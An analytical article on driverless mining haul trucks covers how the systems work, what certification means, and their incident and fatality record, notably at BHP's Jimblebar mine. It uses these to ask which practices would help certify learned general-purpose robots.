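# What decades of autonomous mine haulage reveal about certifying learned robots

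## How driverless haul trucks work, and what it means to certify a machine

Driverless haul trucks are dump trucks that carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines with nobody in the cab. They have been in commercial use since 2008. Each truck is part of an autonomous haulage system, which also includes satellite positioning, a radio network, traffic-control software and a control room.

Haul trucks repeat a loop called the haul cycle. An excavator fills the truck's tray, and the truck hauls the load out of the pit, tips it and drives back empty. Ore usually goes into a crusher, while waste goes over the edge of a tip or into heaps on flat ground. One common model weighs about 218 tonnes empty and 522 tonnes loaded, according to Komatsu's *930E-5 Dump Trucks*. Driving the trucks takes more labour than any other job at an open-cast mine, according to Hamada and Saito, two engineers at Hitachi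 Construction Machinery who described their company's driverless system in 2018. A driverless truck doesn't have to stop for meal breaks or shift changes.

People still work in the pit, driving the excavators, bulldozers, graders and water carts (tankers that wet the roads to keep the dust down). At one mine in 2017, 56 driverless trucks worked among more than 150 crewed vehicles, according to ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Autonomous Haul Trucks Point To Construction’s Future*. Mines therefore keep the trucks inside an autonomous zone, a mapped area that only trained people and suitably equipped vehicles may enter.

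### One trip

Komatsu, the Japanese manufacturer that was first to sell a driverless haulage system, uses two programs, as Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* (2018) explains. At the start of each trip, Dispatch decides where the truck should load and tip, and FrontRunner drives it there. The loading point moves as the excavator digs, so in Hitachi's system the excavator marks the spot and the software generates a route to it.

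The truck finds its position with a satellite receiver and an inertial unit, a set of motion sensors that fills the gaps between satellite fixes. Its computer compares that position with a lane on a digital map and steers to stay in the lane. The mine keeps changing, so the map has to be kept accurate. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the mine-safety regulator at the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum lists failure to update survey plans among the human errors that can send a machine into the wrong place.

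Hamada and Saito's software divides every route into sections and lets only one truck at a time into each, a method they borrowed from railways. As a truck nears the end of its section, it sends a request for the next one. If truck A already holds the section where two roads merge, truck B cannot enter until A has cleared it. Inside its own section, a truck can keep driving without contacting the central system, which saves radio capacity. Hamada and Saito estimated that a network able to handle 29 trucks and 73 crewed vehicles under constant position tracking could handle 50 trucks and 125 crewed vehicles with this method.

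The stretch of road reserved for a driverless truck is its permission line. A crewed vehicle, such as a grader or a pickup, cannot have one because nobody can predict exactly where its driver will go. It carries a site awareness system that broadcasts its position and has a screen showing the driver which stretches of road the trucks have reserved. Hitachi's software also projects a buffer area ahead of each crewed vehicle. If the buffer overlaps a reserved section, the screen shows a warning and the central system orders the truck to slow or stop. Komatsu's screens show the trucks' paths as bold coloured lines and draw a "safety envelope" around every machine.

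Much still depends on the person reading the screen. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, describe a near miss from January 2015 in which the driver of a light vehicle approached an intersection and looked for a truck's permission line. He could not find it and zoomed out, and only then saw the truck's headlights turning towards him. Both vehicles braked and stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.

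Many things in a mine, such as fallen rocks, kangaroos and people on foot, don't broadcast a signal, so the truck carries radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), from the American manufacturer Caterpillar, describes a lidar unit with 64 lasers that fire more than a million times a second from a cylinder turning at 600 revolutions a minute. The unit completes ten sweeps a second, so a truck travelling at 40 km/h covers a little over a metre between sweeps. When something is in the way, the truck can slow, stop or sound its horn. Caterpillar runs these decisions on the truck's own computers so that it can still detect and respond to obstacles when the radio link is weak.

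A driverless haul truck can stop in two modes. In exception mode, it halts for a temporary cause and can set off again by itself once the cause clears. In suspended mode, it stays put until a person deliberately restarts it. People can also force a stop. Caterpillar's *Miners get an inside look at technology* describes a hand-held device that halts every truck within 300 metres, while Komatsu's emergency button halts every driverless truck in the system. A machine's safe state is the condition it should enter when something fails. For a haul truck, this is nearly always standing still with the brakes on, which simplifies the whole design because a truck parked on a closed road costs money but seldom endangers anyone.

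Controllers supervise the fleet but do not steer the trucks. Komatsu's control room typically has two controllers, and a good controller can supervise up to 30 trucks. Rio Tinto runs its Australian trucks from Perth, roughly 1,500 km away, according to Robotics and Automation News (2018). Controllers cannot see the state of the road, wherever they sit, so they rely on people in the pit to tell them when a ramp is wet and then slow the trucks.

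The mine must also be set up and run to suit the trucks. Komatsu told Equipment World that it looks for customers with signs and barricades around the trucks' area, simple fixed courses, wide and well-maintained roads, trained staff, and as few encounters with crewed vehicles as possible. Brian Yureskes, then a Komatsu business director, argued for good mine planning by saying, "When you automate junk what you get is automatic junk." These requirements make up the system's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, traffic and tasks it is meant for. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain.

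### From quarry trials to fleets

Unmanned haul trucks were running a few years before the mid-1990s, when histories of the subject usually start. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023), a study for the US mine-safety research agency NIOSH, and ASME's *Self-Driving Mining Trucks* both start there. But Horii (1992), in *Development of Offroad Unmanned Dump Truck Navigation System*, reported an unmanned Caterpillar truck with an 85-ton payload already in production use at a Japanese limestone quarry, driving at up to 30 km/h without guide wires in the ground. According to Caterpillar's *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise* (2026), the company began its first tests in about 1989 and had two prototypes running in a Texas quarry in the early 1990s.

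Turning a working truck into a product took much longer. Komatsu began testing in 1990 and started a trial in Chile with the copper company Codelco in 2005. The first commercial fleet began operating there in January 2008, at a mine that International Mining identifies as Gabriela Mistral. Rio Tinto's West Angelas iron ore mine in Western Australia followed at the end of that year; Mining Magazine's *Australia goes autonomous* dates Komatsu's announcement to Christmas Day.

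Caterpillar's driverless haul trucks grew out of work on self-driving cars. In 2007 the company helped Carnegie Mellon University equip the car that won the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles in simulated traffic, organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The university then began adapting its perception and planning software for haul trucks, which were due at some of the mining company BHP Billiton's sites by 2010. A pilot did not begin until 2011, and the first commercial trucks started work in 2013 at two Western Australian iron ore mines, Solomon and Jimblebar, according to Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022). The technology is now routine. Komatsu (2026) commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in April 2026, and Caterpillar counted more than 820 of its own in operation that January.

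### What the trucks learn

Very little of this machinery learns in the sense now used in artificial intelligence. Engineers wrote the rule that one truck holds one section, the steering control, and the conditions under which the brakes come on. An investigator can check afterwards whether a truck obeyed them.

Early papers use the words "teaching" and "learning", which can mislead. Okawa, Nagai and colleagues (1992) called their method "teaching-playback" in *Vehicle Control of Unmanned Dump Trucks*. A driver took the truck along the desired path once, the computer stored the path as a series of points, and the truck then repeated it. Because such a truck only replays a recording, it cannot generalise to a road it has not stored.

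Perception is the clearest exception. Lidar pulses bounce off dust as well as rocks, and when Caterpillar first bought its lidar, trucks stopped for dust nearly 200 times a day. Jagath Samaraweera, a consultant for the company's haulage system, credits machine learning with ending the problem and says the trucks no longer even slow down for dust. He does not explain what kind of model the company uses or how it tested the model. The change is a small part of a large system, but it matters for safety because the truck may drive through whatever the software classifies as dust. Newer entrants go further. Pronto, which sells a retrofit kit based on cameras and satellite positioning, advertises machine-learning object detection as a way to reduce false alarms, according to a vendor's description on SourceHere.

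A learned robot's behaviour comes mainly from a trained neural network rather than from rules that engineers wrote. The network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets from examples. In a foundation-model robot, one large general model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" and outputs movements. No engineer wrote a line of code that makes such a robot stop for a child, so a reviewer has no such line to read and approve. A haul truck is not a learned robot by this definition, even if it uses a neural network to filter dust out of its sensor data, because its route, right of way and emergency stops still follow written rules.

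### Four meanings of certification

People who ask whether an autonomous machine "is certified" may have any of four things in mind, and a machine can have one without the others. The Western Australian code of 2015 is a convenient place to see them side by side. (A code of practice there is guidance that courts may use as evidence. Mines can meet the law in another way if it is at least as safe.)

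Component testing is the narrowest form of certification. The Department of Mines and Petroleum expects the companies that build a system to provide assurance of "certification-type testing", such as checks that radio interference does not disrupt the electronics. Much of this testing belongs to functional safety, the discipline of showing that the parts of a control system that prevent harm fail rarely enough. This testing is necessary, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick call faith that it assures the safety of the entire system "misplaced".

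In October 2018, a driverless truck had stopped on a ramp, and other trucks were passing it in a single lane. A worker climbed in, started it and drove it manually up the ramp into the path of a truck coming from behind, and the two collided. The site awareness system in the restarted truck did not begin broadcasting the truck's position immediately, and the driver had no indication in the cab of the delay. Every component had functioned as intended, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out, so testing each part alone would have found nothing wrong.

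A claim of conformity with a standard covers the machine as a whole and stays with it from one mine to the next. The main standard here, ISO 17757 from the International Organization for Standardization, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining and requires a risk assessment for them. It was still in draft when the department wrote its code.

Approval of a site's plan applies only to that site. Under the 2015 rules, a company opening a new mine had to submit a project management plan to the department. The department treated bringing driverless machines to an existing mine as a substantial change that called for an addendum. The plan had to set out the system's limitations, the boundaries of the autonomous area, the layers of protection, the training program, the emergency response and the means of investigating failures. The regulator was therefore judging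 how a system would work with a particular mine's roads and workforce, so a truck model with years of good service elsewhere still needed a plan for its new mine.

Permission to keep operating lasts until somebody withdraws it, and is seldom a document. In Western Australia a government inspector could issue a prohibition notice, and mines had to report certain events that might lead to one. The department's list of reportable events includes a moving truck failing to stop on command, a truck starting without an all-clear and a truck leaving its designated area, but not a truck failing to start. Mines also halt their own fleets. One did so in June 2014 after a person calibrating a truck apparently switched it into manual mode by accident and it ran up the earth bank at the roadside.

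Driverless trucks have met all four kinds of scrutiny in surroundings that make this much easier. The lanes are mapped, the road's owner controls who uses it, and stopping is almost always acceptable. A general-purpose robot in a warehouse, hospital or home may have none of these advantages, and its behaviour is learned in training, so nobody can inspect it line by line. Which of the practices behind the trucks' record would help to certify such a robot, and which work only because a mine is a limited, controlled environment?

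## The incident record of driverless trucks

Mining practices are worth copying only if driverless trucks have a good safety record. Judging that record requires knowing how many incidents the trucks have had and how much they have driven. Fleet counts are the closest available approximation of how much they have driven worldwide.

### Where the trucks are

In July 2025 the world's surface mines had 3,832 driverless haul trucks, 84% more than a year earlier. China had 2,090, Australia 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208, according to GlobalData figures reported by Mining Technology. China's fleet had nearly quadrupled from 562 in twelve months. A year later the worldwide total was 5,684, with 3,843 in China, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The count outside China rose by only about 100 that year.

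These totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, so they overstate the amount of driverless haulage. Suppliers' own totals aren't directly comparable. EACON, which fits driverless systems to several makers' trucks, reports more than 3,000 deliveries. The trade publication Skillings warns against adding that number to Komatsu's 1,000, because EACON counts deliveries and Komatsu counts trucks it has put into service.

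About two-thirds of the trucks are in China, but when Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident data internationally, they found detailed descriptions only from Australian authorities. The trucks differ too. The Chinese manufacturers Tonly and LGMG now lead the market, and one of Tonly's driverless models is in the 90-tonne class, while Komatsu's 930E carries 290 tonnes. An Australian incident rate may not hold for a Chinese coal mine with smaller trucks and another company's software.

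The United States illustrates why exposure matters. Haight and Burgess-Limerick did a word search of 91,957 injury and near-miss reports that the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) collected between 2010 and 2020. They found 76 cases that seemed to concern automation, but on closer reading none involved automated mining equipment. The cases concerned conveyors, automatic doors, machines that stack goods on pallets and, in one instance, an automatic welding shield.

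The most likely explanation is that American mines had almost no driverless trucks to report on. As late as May 2021, Australia had 561 of the world's 769 and Canada had 143, according to Mining Technology, leaving 65 for all other countries, including Chile and China. Haight and Burgess-Limerick explained in *Mining Automation* (2023) that they had set out to study countries further into automation than the United States. Their word search could also have missed a case if the report didn't mention automation. Either way, the lack of cases is not evidence that the trucks are safe. Later American data may cover more driverless trucks, since Komatsu's 1,000th went to a gold mine in Nevada.

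### Jimblebar's 998 incidents

The most detailed study follows one Western Australian iron ore mine as it changed from drivers to full automation. For *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) read 1,223 of the mine's internal incident reports from the financial years 2014 to 2018, of which 998 involved a haul truck. For each of those 998, they recorded whether a person or the computer was in control, what had happened and the underlying hazard. They don't name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as BHP's Jimblebar.

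Crewed trucks had 566 of the incidents and driverless trucks had 432. Per million hours driven, crewed trucks had 968 incidents and driverless trucks had 866, about a tenth fewer.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a much more striking figure from the same work, a fall of more than 90% in Jimblebar's incident rate, from 590 per million hours to 51. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues repeated the 90% figure in 2024 as an example of how much lower the collision risk is with driverless trucks.

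The two results differ because the 90% compares the first and last years of the study, not crewed and driverless trucks. The rate is for the whole site and pools both kinds of truck. The full series from the paper, published in the World Safety Journal (2022), is as follows.

| Financial year | Haul-truck incidents per million hours, whole site |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589.1 |
| 2015 | 857.9 |
| 2016 | 723.6 |
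| 2017 | 540.0 |
| 2018 | 51.0 |

The rate rose by nearly half in the second year, and by the fourth it was 8% below its first-year level. Almost all of the fall came in the final year. The mine had been adding driverless trucks throughout, so automation alone doesn't easily explain a tenfold drop in twelve months. A change in what people reported, or in how the mine counted hours, could produce a drop like that. Pascoe and colleagues attribute the drop to more truck hours and fewer incidents, but don't give the hours for each year.

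Pascoe and colleagues' averages also conflict with their yearly figures. They give an average of 921.4 incidents per million hours for both kinds of truck over the whole period, but an average can't exceed the highest yearly rate, which was 857.9. At a rate of 921.4, 998 incidents imply about 1.08 million hours of driving, while the yearly rates imply at least 1.16 million. The averages and the yearly figures therefore can't rest on the same count of hours, and they don't explain the mismatch. Neither the 10% nor the 90% is reliable enough to quote as the effect of removing the driver.

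The incident types are more informative than the rates. This table groups the categories in the World Safety Journal paper.

| What happened | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was hurt | 136 | 3 |
| Truck hit another machine, or a machine hit it | 135 | 33 |
| Someone broke a site procedure | 102 | 32 |
| Truck failed to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Contact with the crusher | 24 | 1 |
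| Truck slid on the road | 20 | no separate category |
| Truck left its assigned lane | no such category | 190 |
| System detected a possible collision course | no such category | 135 |
| Other | 75 | 38 |
| Total | 566 | 432 |

Three-quarters of the driverless incidents fall into two categories that don't exist for crewed trucks. A driverless truck's computer detects when the truck leaves its lane, whereas a driver who drifts wide and steers back is unlikely to report it. Many of the detected collision courses may be conflicts that the system resolved. If so, the rate of 866 makes driverless trucks look worse than they were.

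The researchers first searched the Jimblebar mine's database for health and safety incidents only, and some events they had heard about didn't come up. Staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents under "financial" impact, so a count of "safety" incidents alone would have missed them. That classification makes some sense from the mine's point of view, because a truck that slides off course with nobody aboard costs money and hurts no one.

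Injuries show the clearest difference. Based on the hours implied by the two average rates, crewed trucks had about 233 injuries per million hours and driverless trucks had 6. The hours may be wrong, but no likely error would explain the gap. Most of the drivers' injuries were to backs, necks and shoulders, from long hours in the seat, rough roads and heavy rocks dropping into the tray. All three people hurt in the driverless operation were working on a truck. One strained a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was hurt when a truck's retarder (a braking device) came on suddenly during a test, and a technician put a hand into a spinning lidar that looked still. Automation prevented most of the injuries seen on crewed trucks by removing the driver, which would have worked however well the software drove.

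The driverless trucks' record of zero incidents of failing to give way has a different cause. Crewed trucks had 74 such incidents because drivers forgot the priority rules, misread them or didn't see the other truck. The driverless system lets only one truck at a time hold a section of road, so no driver has to remember or interpret a priority rule. Fixed lanes into the crusher had much the same effect on collisions there. These engineering gains rely on mapped roads and a central system that decides who goes first. A robot that shares a hospital corridor with visitors can't reserve it in the same way.

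The trucks also changed during the study. In the early stages, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone at 60 km/h braked at once, which could throw it out of its lane. The trucks gained access to other vehicles' predicted paths only after a collision with a water cart in 2014. A five-year average mixes the early system with the later one, so it is a poor guide to a truck that a mine buys today.

Pascoe and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one mine with one product, that they had to interpret the incident descriptions, and that people may not have reported everything. Pascoe had also worked on the day-to-day running of a driverless haulage system, which probably helped him understand the reports but means the study isn't an outsider's audit.

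### Incidents that reached the regulator

Western Australia's mine-safety regulator publishes short summaries of incidents so that other mines can learn from them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick went through the summaries for January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 that involved automated equipment. Eight concerned drill rigs and 53 concerned driverless haul trucks. They describe the truck incidents as follows:

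- In 18, a crewed vehicle crossed into a truck's permission line and the truck braked. Seven of these ended in a collision.
- In 10, a truck lost traction on a wet road.
- In 10, a mechanical or electrical part failed, and the truck hit a roadside bank, for example, or braked hard and lost control.
- In three, a person was driving the truck manually.
- Six were one-off events. They include a truck that reversed into a parked one, and the restarted truck of October 2018 that drove into another's path.

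That makes 47. Haight and Burgess-Limerick don't assign the other six to a type.

The one-off events included a lightning strike in January 2018 that blew up a tyre and damaged the cab of an empty truck on a ramp. The mine reported it as a potentially serious occurrence. Haight and Burgess-Limerick prefer to call it a serious incident that automation avoided, because a driver might otherwise have been in the cab.

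We can't calculate an accident rate from this list, because there are no matching driving hours and the number of driverless trucks grew enormously over those eleven years. There is also no equivalent list for crewed trucks. The list includes only a small share of incidents. Jimblebar alone logged 432 driverless incidents in five years, eight times as many as the regulator's summaries contain for the whole state over all eleven. Mines don't have to report every incident they record, so a change in the reporting threshold could change the state's total substantially even if the trucks behaved the same.

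The summaries are better evidence of what kinds of things go wrong. A third of them involve a crewed vehicle getting in a truck's way, which is also the kind of incident most likely to hurt somebody. The person in the crewed vehicle doesn't always report it. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a driverless truck that had braked for it. The light vehicle's driver neither stopped nor told a supervisor, and the incident was discovered from the truck's recordings. If the truck had also had a driver, the incident would probably have gone unrecorded unless one of the two reported it. Because driverless trucks record more of these incidents, a driverless fleet looks more dangerous than a crewed one with the same number of close calls.

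The summaries also cover only incidents within the state. They leave out, for instance, a case reported by Australia's Mining Monthly in which a driverless truck reversed into a crewed excavator at a Queensland coal mine.

### What the mining companies report

Rio Tinto and BHP have each compared their driverless and crewed operations and found a large advantage for the driverless ones. Neither comparison is independent, because the companies chose the measure, collected the data and have large investments in the technology. The numbers could still be right, but an outsider can't check them without the event counts and the driving hours.

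According to figures Rio Tinto gave Haight and Burgess-Limerick, its sites with driverless trucks had 0.27 collision near misses per million truck-hours and its sites with crewed trucks had 2.76, about ten times as many. These rates account for fleet size but not for location. About half of Rio Tinto's surface sites use driverless trucks, and most of those are in Australia, so the crewed group contains far more mines in other countries, where the roads, weather, training and regulators may differ. Haight and Burgess-Limerick acknowledge this problem. A comparison within Western Australia would be fairer, but about 82% of Rio Tinto's iron ore trucks there are already driverless, which leaves few crewed trucks for comparison.

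The driverless rate may also be based on very few events. If 300 trucks each ran for 6,000 hours a year, they would drive 1.8 million hours a year in total, and at Rio Tinto's rate they would have a near miss about once every two years. One or two extra events would change the rate a lot.

It is also unclear what Rio Tinto counts as a near miss. According to the Pascoe figures, Jimblebar's driverless trucks detected a possible collision course about 270 times per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate for near misses. Driving at the two companies can't differ that much, so Rio Tinto must be using a far narrower definition. A narrow definition is reasonable if the company applies it the same way everywhere, but that is harder when a computer flags the events at one site and drivers have to report them at another.

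BHP's best-known figure is that driverless trucks at Jimblebar have had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without them, as the trade magazine AMSJ reported in *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. Because the figure comes from a single automated mine, it can't separate the effect of automation from anything else unusual about Jimblebar. Laura Tyler, then BHP's chief technical officer, told the World Mining Congress that near misses with the potential to kill had fallen by 90% where the company had automated its trucks at Jimblebar and Newman, according to AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities*. The two figures can't be averaged or used to confirm each other, because they count different events and only the 90% measures a change over time.

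The trucks' contribution is hard to isolate in a third BHP figure. Across the company's Western Australian iron ore mines, events with the potential to kill fell by 65% between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. BHP credited part of the fall to technology and automation, a category that included a separate anti-collision program for mobile equipment. Mines become safer for many reasons, so attributing the whole fall to the trucks would overstate their effect.

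The better roads and barriers that Komatsu looks for when a mine prepares for driverless trucks would probably reduce collisions even if the mine kept its drivers. None of the published comparisons separates the effect of the better roads from the effect of the software. Separating them would require following several mines through the changeover and comparing them with mines that improved their roads but kept their drivers, using one definition of an incident and published hours.

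The company figures all show an improvement, and the types of incident at Jimblebar are good reason to believe it. One would expect fewer collisions between haul trucks from a system that reserves the road for one truck at a time. I would put much less weight on the size of the improvement.

### Deaths

Haul trucks with drivers regularly kill people. According to NIOSH, they were involved in 6 of the 28 fatal accidents at American mines in 2017 and 6 of the 27 in 2018. Pascoe and colleagues cite a state figure of five fatal haul-truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) records a July 2026 collision between a crewed haul truck and a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine, which killed a passenger in the light vehicle and left the truck's driver unhurt.

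*Analysis of U.S. Surface Mining Haul-Truck-Related Fatalities* (Homer, Bickson and colleagues, 2022) is based on the official reports on 54 fatal accidents between January 2005 and June 2021. In 21 of them, the truck went through or over a berm, the earth bank along the edge of a haul road, and fell into a pit or into water. Another 12 happened at dump points, where the truck backed over the edge or the ground gave way beneath it. All 33 of these accidents killed the driver or someone else in the truck. In 13 more, a truck struck a person, a vehicle or another object. The remaining eight included falls, a fire and people crushed while working on a stationary truck.

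With nobody in the cab, those 33 accidents would probably have led to the loss of a truck but no deaths. This is the best argument for driverless haulage, and it doesn't depend on the software driving better than a person. But an empty cab doesn't protect people outside the truck. Of the 13 collisions, five involved light vehicles and three involved people on foot, and both are still present in an autonomous zone. A robot that works among people doesn't have the safety benefit of an empty cab, because everyone it might hurt is already outside it.

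One web search each in English, Spanish and Chinese turned up no report of a driverless haul truck killing anyone, and none of the Western Australian summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote describes such a death. The search was limited, especially for China, which has most of the trucks, and it could easily have missed a local report of a death there.

It is unclear whether two other deaths involved driverless trucks. In April 2025, an accident at the Antamina mine in Peru killed a senior operations manager and injured another employee, as Pizzoleo (2025) reported in *Peru*. It can't be counted either way without knowing what vehicle, if any, was involved. In the United States, a miner died in July 2026 when the haul truck he was driving collided with another, according to MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026). MSHA's summary does not indicate whether the other truck had a driver.

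Even a confirmed record of zero deaths would be limited evidence of safety. Western Australia's five fatal incidents occurred over thirteen years in which people drove nearly all of the state's haul trucks. At that rate, a much smaller driverless fleet could go years without a death by luck alone.

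## The 2014 water-cart collision and the separation of trucks from people

The most common truck incident in Western Australia's summaries is a crewed vehicle getting in the way of a driverless one. One of the best documented cases happened at Jimblebar on 16 August 2014, when a driverless truck and a water cart collided and the water cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

The trucks were hauling waste on the night shift. A controller directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to position itself under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor. The intersection and the loop existed in the control software, but no signs or markings on the ground warned drivers that trucks might turn there. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck's assigned path, realised too late where it was going and tried to get clear. The truck detected the water cart,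 but it was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time.

WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, the state regulator's report, gives three direct causes. The paths of the two vehicles crossed. The mine had released the loop for use in the software without marking the intersection on the ground or telling people what it was for. The truck detected the water cart, but its speed and response time meant it could not prevent the collision. The report also gives two contributory causes. The mine had inadequate procedures for managing changes to the roads in its control system, and the water cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, though the cart had a screen for following it.

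Before the collision, the mine had opened a junction that nobody could see from the road, and had not announced it. The screen was the only warning, and the driver had to notice it at night while driving. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that the collision began with the driver's loss of awareness, which is a fair description of only the last few seconds.

The rule of one truck to a section didn't prevent the collision, because a water cart doesn't need permission to move and can drive into a section that a truck has reserved. Suppliers later added path prediction, which lets a truck slow down earlier for a vehicle heading its way. In its 2015 code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum listed the failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the risks that mines should consider.

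### Getting into the zone

To keep people and trucks apart, the department expects a mine to control the autonomous zone's entry and exit points, put up signs and perimeter protection, and consider building separate roads for light vehicles. Even a rescue team needs a briefing from someone on the autonomous mining team before entering, and may need that person as an escort.

The control room handles many requests for access. Operators complained to Haight and Burgess-Limerick that routine requests interrupt other work that needs sustained concentration.

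A vehicle without a site awareness system may enter only with an escort vehicle that has one. The driverless trucks receive the escort's position but not that of the vehicle it accompanies, which they can detect only with radar and lidar. At Jimblebar, the technology could not tell an unequipped vehicle from a tumbleweed or a road divider, according to Pascoe and colleagues' paper in the World Safety Journal.

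The Jimblebar records include four cases in which an unequipped vehicle became separated from its escorts. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also heard of a service vehicle that had no site awareness system and drove through an autonomous zone without an escort, in breach of the mine's procedures. In such cases, the only remaining protections are the truck's own sensors and the other driver's eyesight.

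### Screens and buffer areas

Drivers whose vehicles carry the system are meant to use its screen to stay out of the trucks' reserved roads. If a vehicle's buffer area still overlaps one of those roads, the truck slows or stops.

Seven of the 18 encroachments in the regulator's summaries ended in a collision. The state's rules make a near miss only potentially reportable, so the summaries probably leave out many successful stops and overstate how often braking fails. Jimblebar's system alone detected 135 possible collision courses in five years.

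Drivers have had several kinds of problems using the screen. The driver in the January 2015 near miss could not find the truck's permission line on it. In March 2016 a water-cart driver wetting a ramp saw a truck on the screen and judged that there was enough room to turn. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. During a night shift in June 2019, another water cart entered an intersection in front of a truck. A light tower was facing the windscreen, so the driver had relied on the map display and misread the truck's location. The water cart stopped three metres from the truck.

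In a fourth summary, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote without a date, a light vehicle stopped about four metres from an empty truck at a Y-shaped intersection. The light vehicle's driver had been concentrating on the screen, which was between the front seats, well away from the view through the windscreen. The intersection also did not follow the mine's own traffic plan, and the mine was rebuilding it as a T.

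Telling drivers to watch the screen more closely would therefore not solve the problem. It might have prevented the 2014 collision, but the driver at the Y-shaped intersection was already watching the screen instead of the road. Better screens might help in both cases. Pascoe and colleagues describe the audible warning at Jimblebar as only "a subtle beep".

The hardest place to keep watch is around the excavator, where bulldozers and other clean-up machines push spilled rock out of the trucks' way. The system can move a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and dozer operators who were not looking at their displays suddenly found a lane running through the place where they were working. Pascoe and colleagues attribute 66 of Jimblebar's 432 driverless incidents to interactions with clean-up machines, compared with three of the 566 crewed incidents. The real change is smaller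 than these counts suggest, because the driverless system records more of its close calls. Still, the work does not suit a screen, because the operator has to watch the blade. Pascoe and colleagues describe a grader operator in the crewed part of the mine who reversed in front of a haul truck while watching the blade.

The position data can also make trucks react unnecessarily. When a clean-up machine moved about continuously, its icon on the virtual map sometimes flipped round and trucks reacted to it. The mine recorded three such incidents, and two more in which the virtual buffer around a machine caused trucks to brake instantly. A larger buffer gives a truck more time to stop for a person, but it would also cause more unnecessary stops in a crowded loading area.

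### Locked areas and wrong maps

Sometimes people need a whole work area to themselves, for instance to inspect it or deal with a breakdown. When Jimblebar's trucks had drivers, someone in a light vehicle closed the area by radio. Truck drivers who did not hear the call, or did not notice the light vehicle, sometimes drove in anyway.

With driverless trucks, the person in the light vehicle locks the area in the control system to keep trucks out, which removes the problem of missed radio calls. Trucks can still enter if the person forgets the lock or doesn't press the button properly, and at Jimblebar they drove into work areas for both reasons. Pascoe and colleagues count six incidents in which virtual zones were missing or wrongly applied. The number is small, but the mistake is dangerous because the person who makes it is usually one of the people the lock is meant to protect. A truck driver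 who had missed a radio call might still have seen people ahead and stopped, whereas a driverless truck has only its obstacle sensors to detect them.

A boundary can also be in the wrong place. In May 2018 someone at a Western Australian mine updated the boundary for a driverless drill rig so that it could move to another part of its drilling pattern, but the new boundary was incorrect. The rig drove past a line of cones into an area where people were drilling, and stopped about 15 metres from a crewed rig after workers called the control room. The driverless rig had stayed inside the boundary it was given, so the geofence had not failed in the usual sense.

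At Jimblebar's waste dumps, trucks reversed over earth banks that surveyors had not yet added to the virtual map. A truck would correctly detect the bank and stop. A technician relying on the virtual map would see nothing behind the truck and override the stop, and the truck would carry on reversing towards its assigned tipping point. In another case, the trucks were following dump plans based on the wrong survey.

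Damage at a waste dump with nobody nearby mostly just costs money. The same kind of mismatch between software and ground caused the water-cart collision, but on a road that people used. Surveying therefore has to replace some of what drivers used to check by sight, and a mine has to update its surveys as fast as the pit changes.

### Trusting the truck to stop

A driver can also know where the truck is and still drive in front of it. This may have happened in January 2018, when a light vehicle cut in front of a turning truck, an incident discovered only from the truck's recordings. The truck had already reserved its path, and the site's rules required the light vehicle to give way.

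Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop and deliberately drove in front of it, because they find it hard to believe that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck less than 10 metres away. This is an inference, because the summary does not include the driver's explanation. If they are right, the safety system had changed the driver's behaviour for the worse. Each time a truck brakes for someone who cuts in, that person has one more reason to expect the next truck to do the same. A truck needs much more room to stop on a wet road, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that a habit of driving in front of trucks could easily kill someone if a truck loses traction.

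People at Jimblebar also overtook stationary trucks without first taking control of them, even though a driverless truck can move off at any time and has limited ability to detect anything at its side. It's unclear whether they trusted the truck to stay still, didn't know that it could move or were in a hurry.

Bad decisions at intersections predate driverless trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* lists interactions between vehicles, equipment and pedestrians among the leading factors in high-potential incidents across the state's mines, whether or not they use driverless trucks. But when a truck has a driver, two people can notice a conflict and either can give way. A driverless truck leaves only one person to do this, and that person may have come to rely on the truck's brakes.

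### Why underground mines can keep everyone out

Some underground mines avoid most of these problems by keeping everyone out of the area where their loaders work. The loaders scoop up broken ore and carry it through tunnels to a dumping point. More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006. An operator in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives off, tips its load and returns by itself.

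Mines usually clear all other machines and everyone on foot out of the loaders' working area. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries associated with these loaders, and they attribute this at least partly to isolation. But they also mention incidents in which someone activated automated equipment in an isolated area while people were still at another working face inside it.

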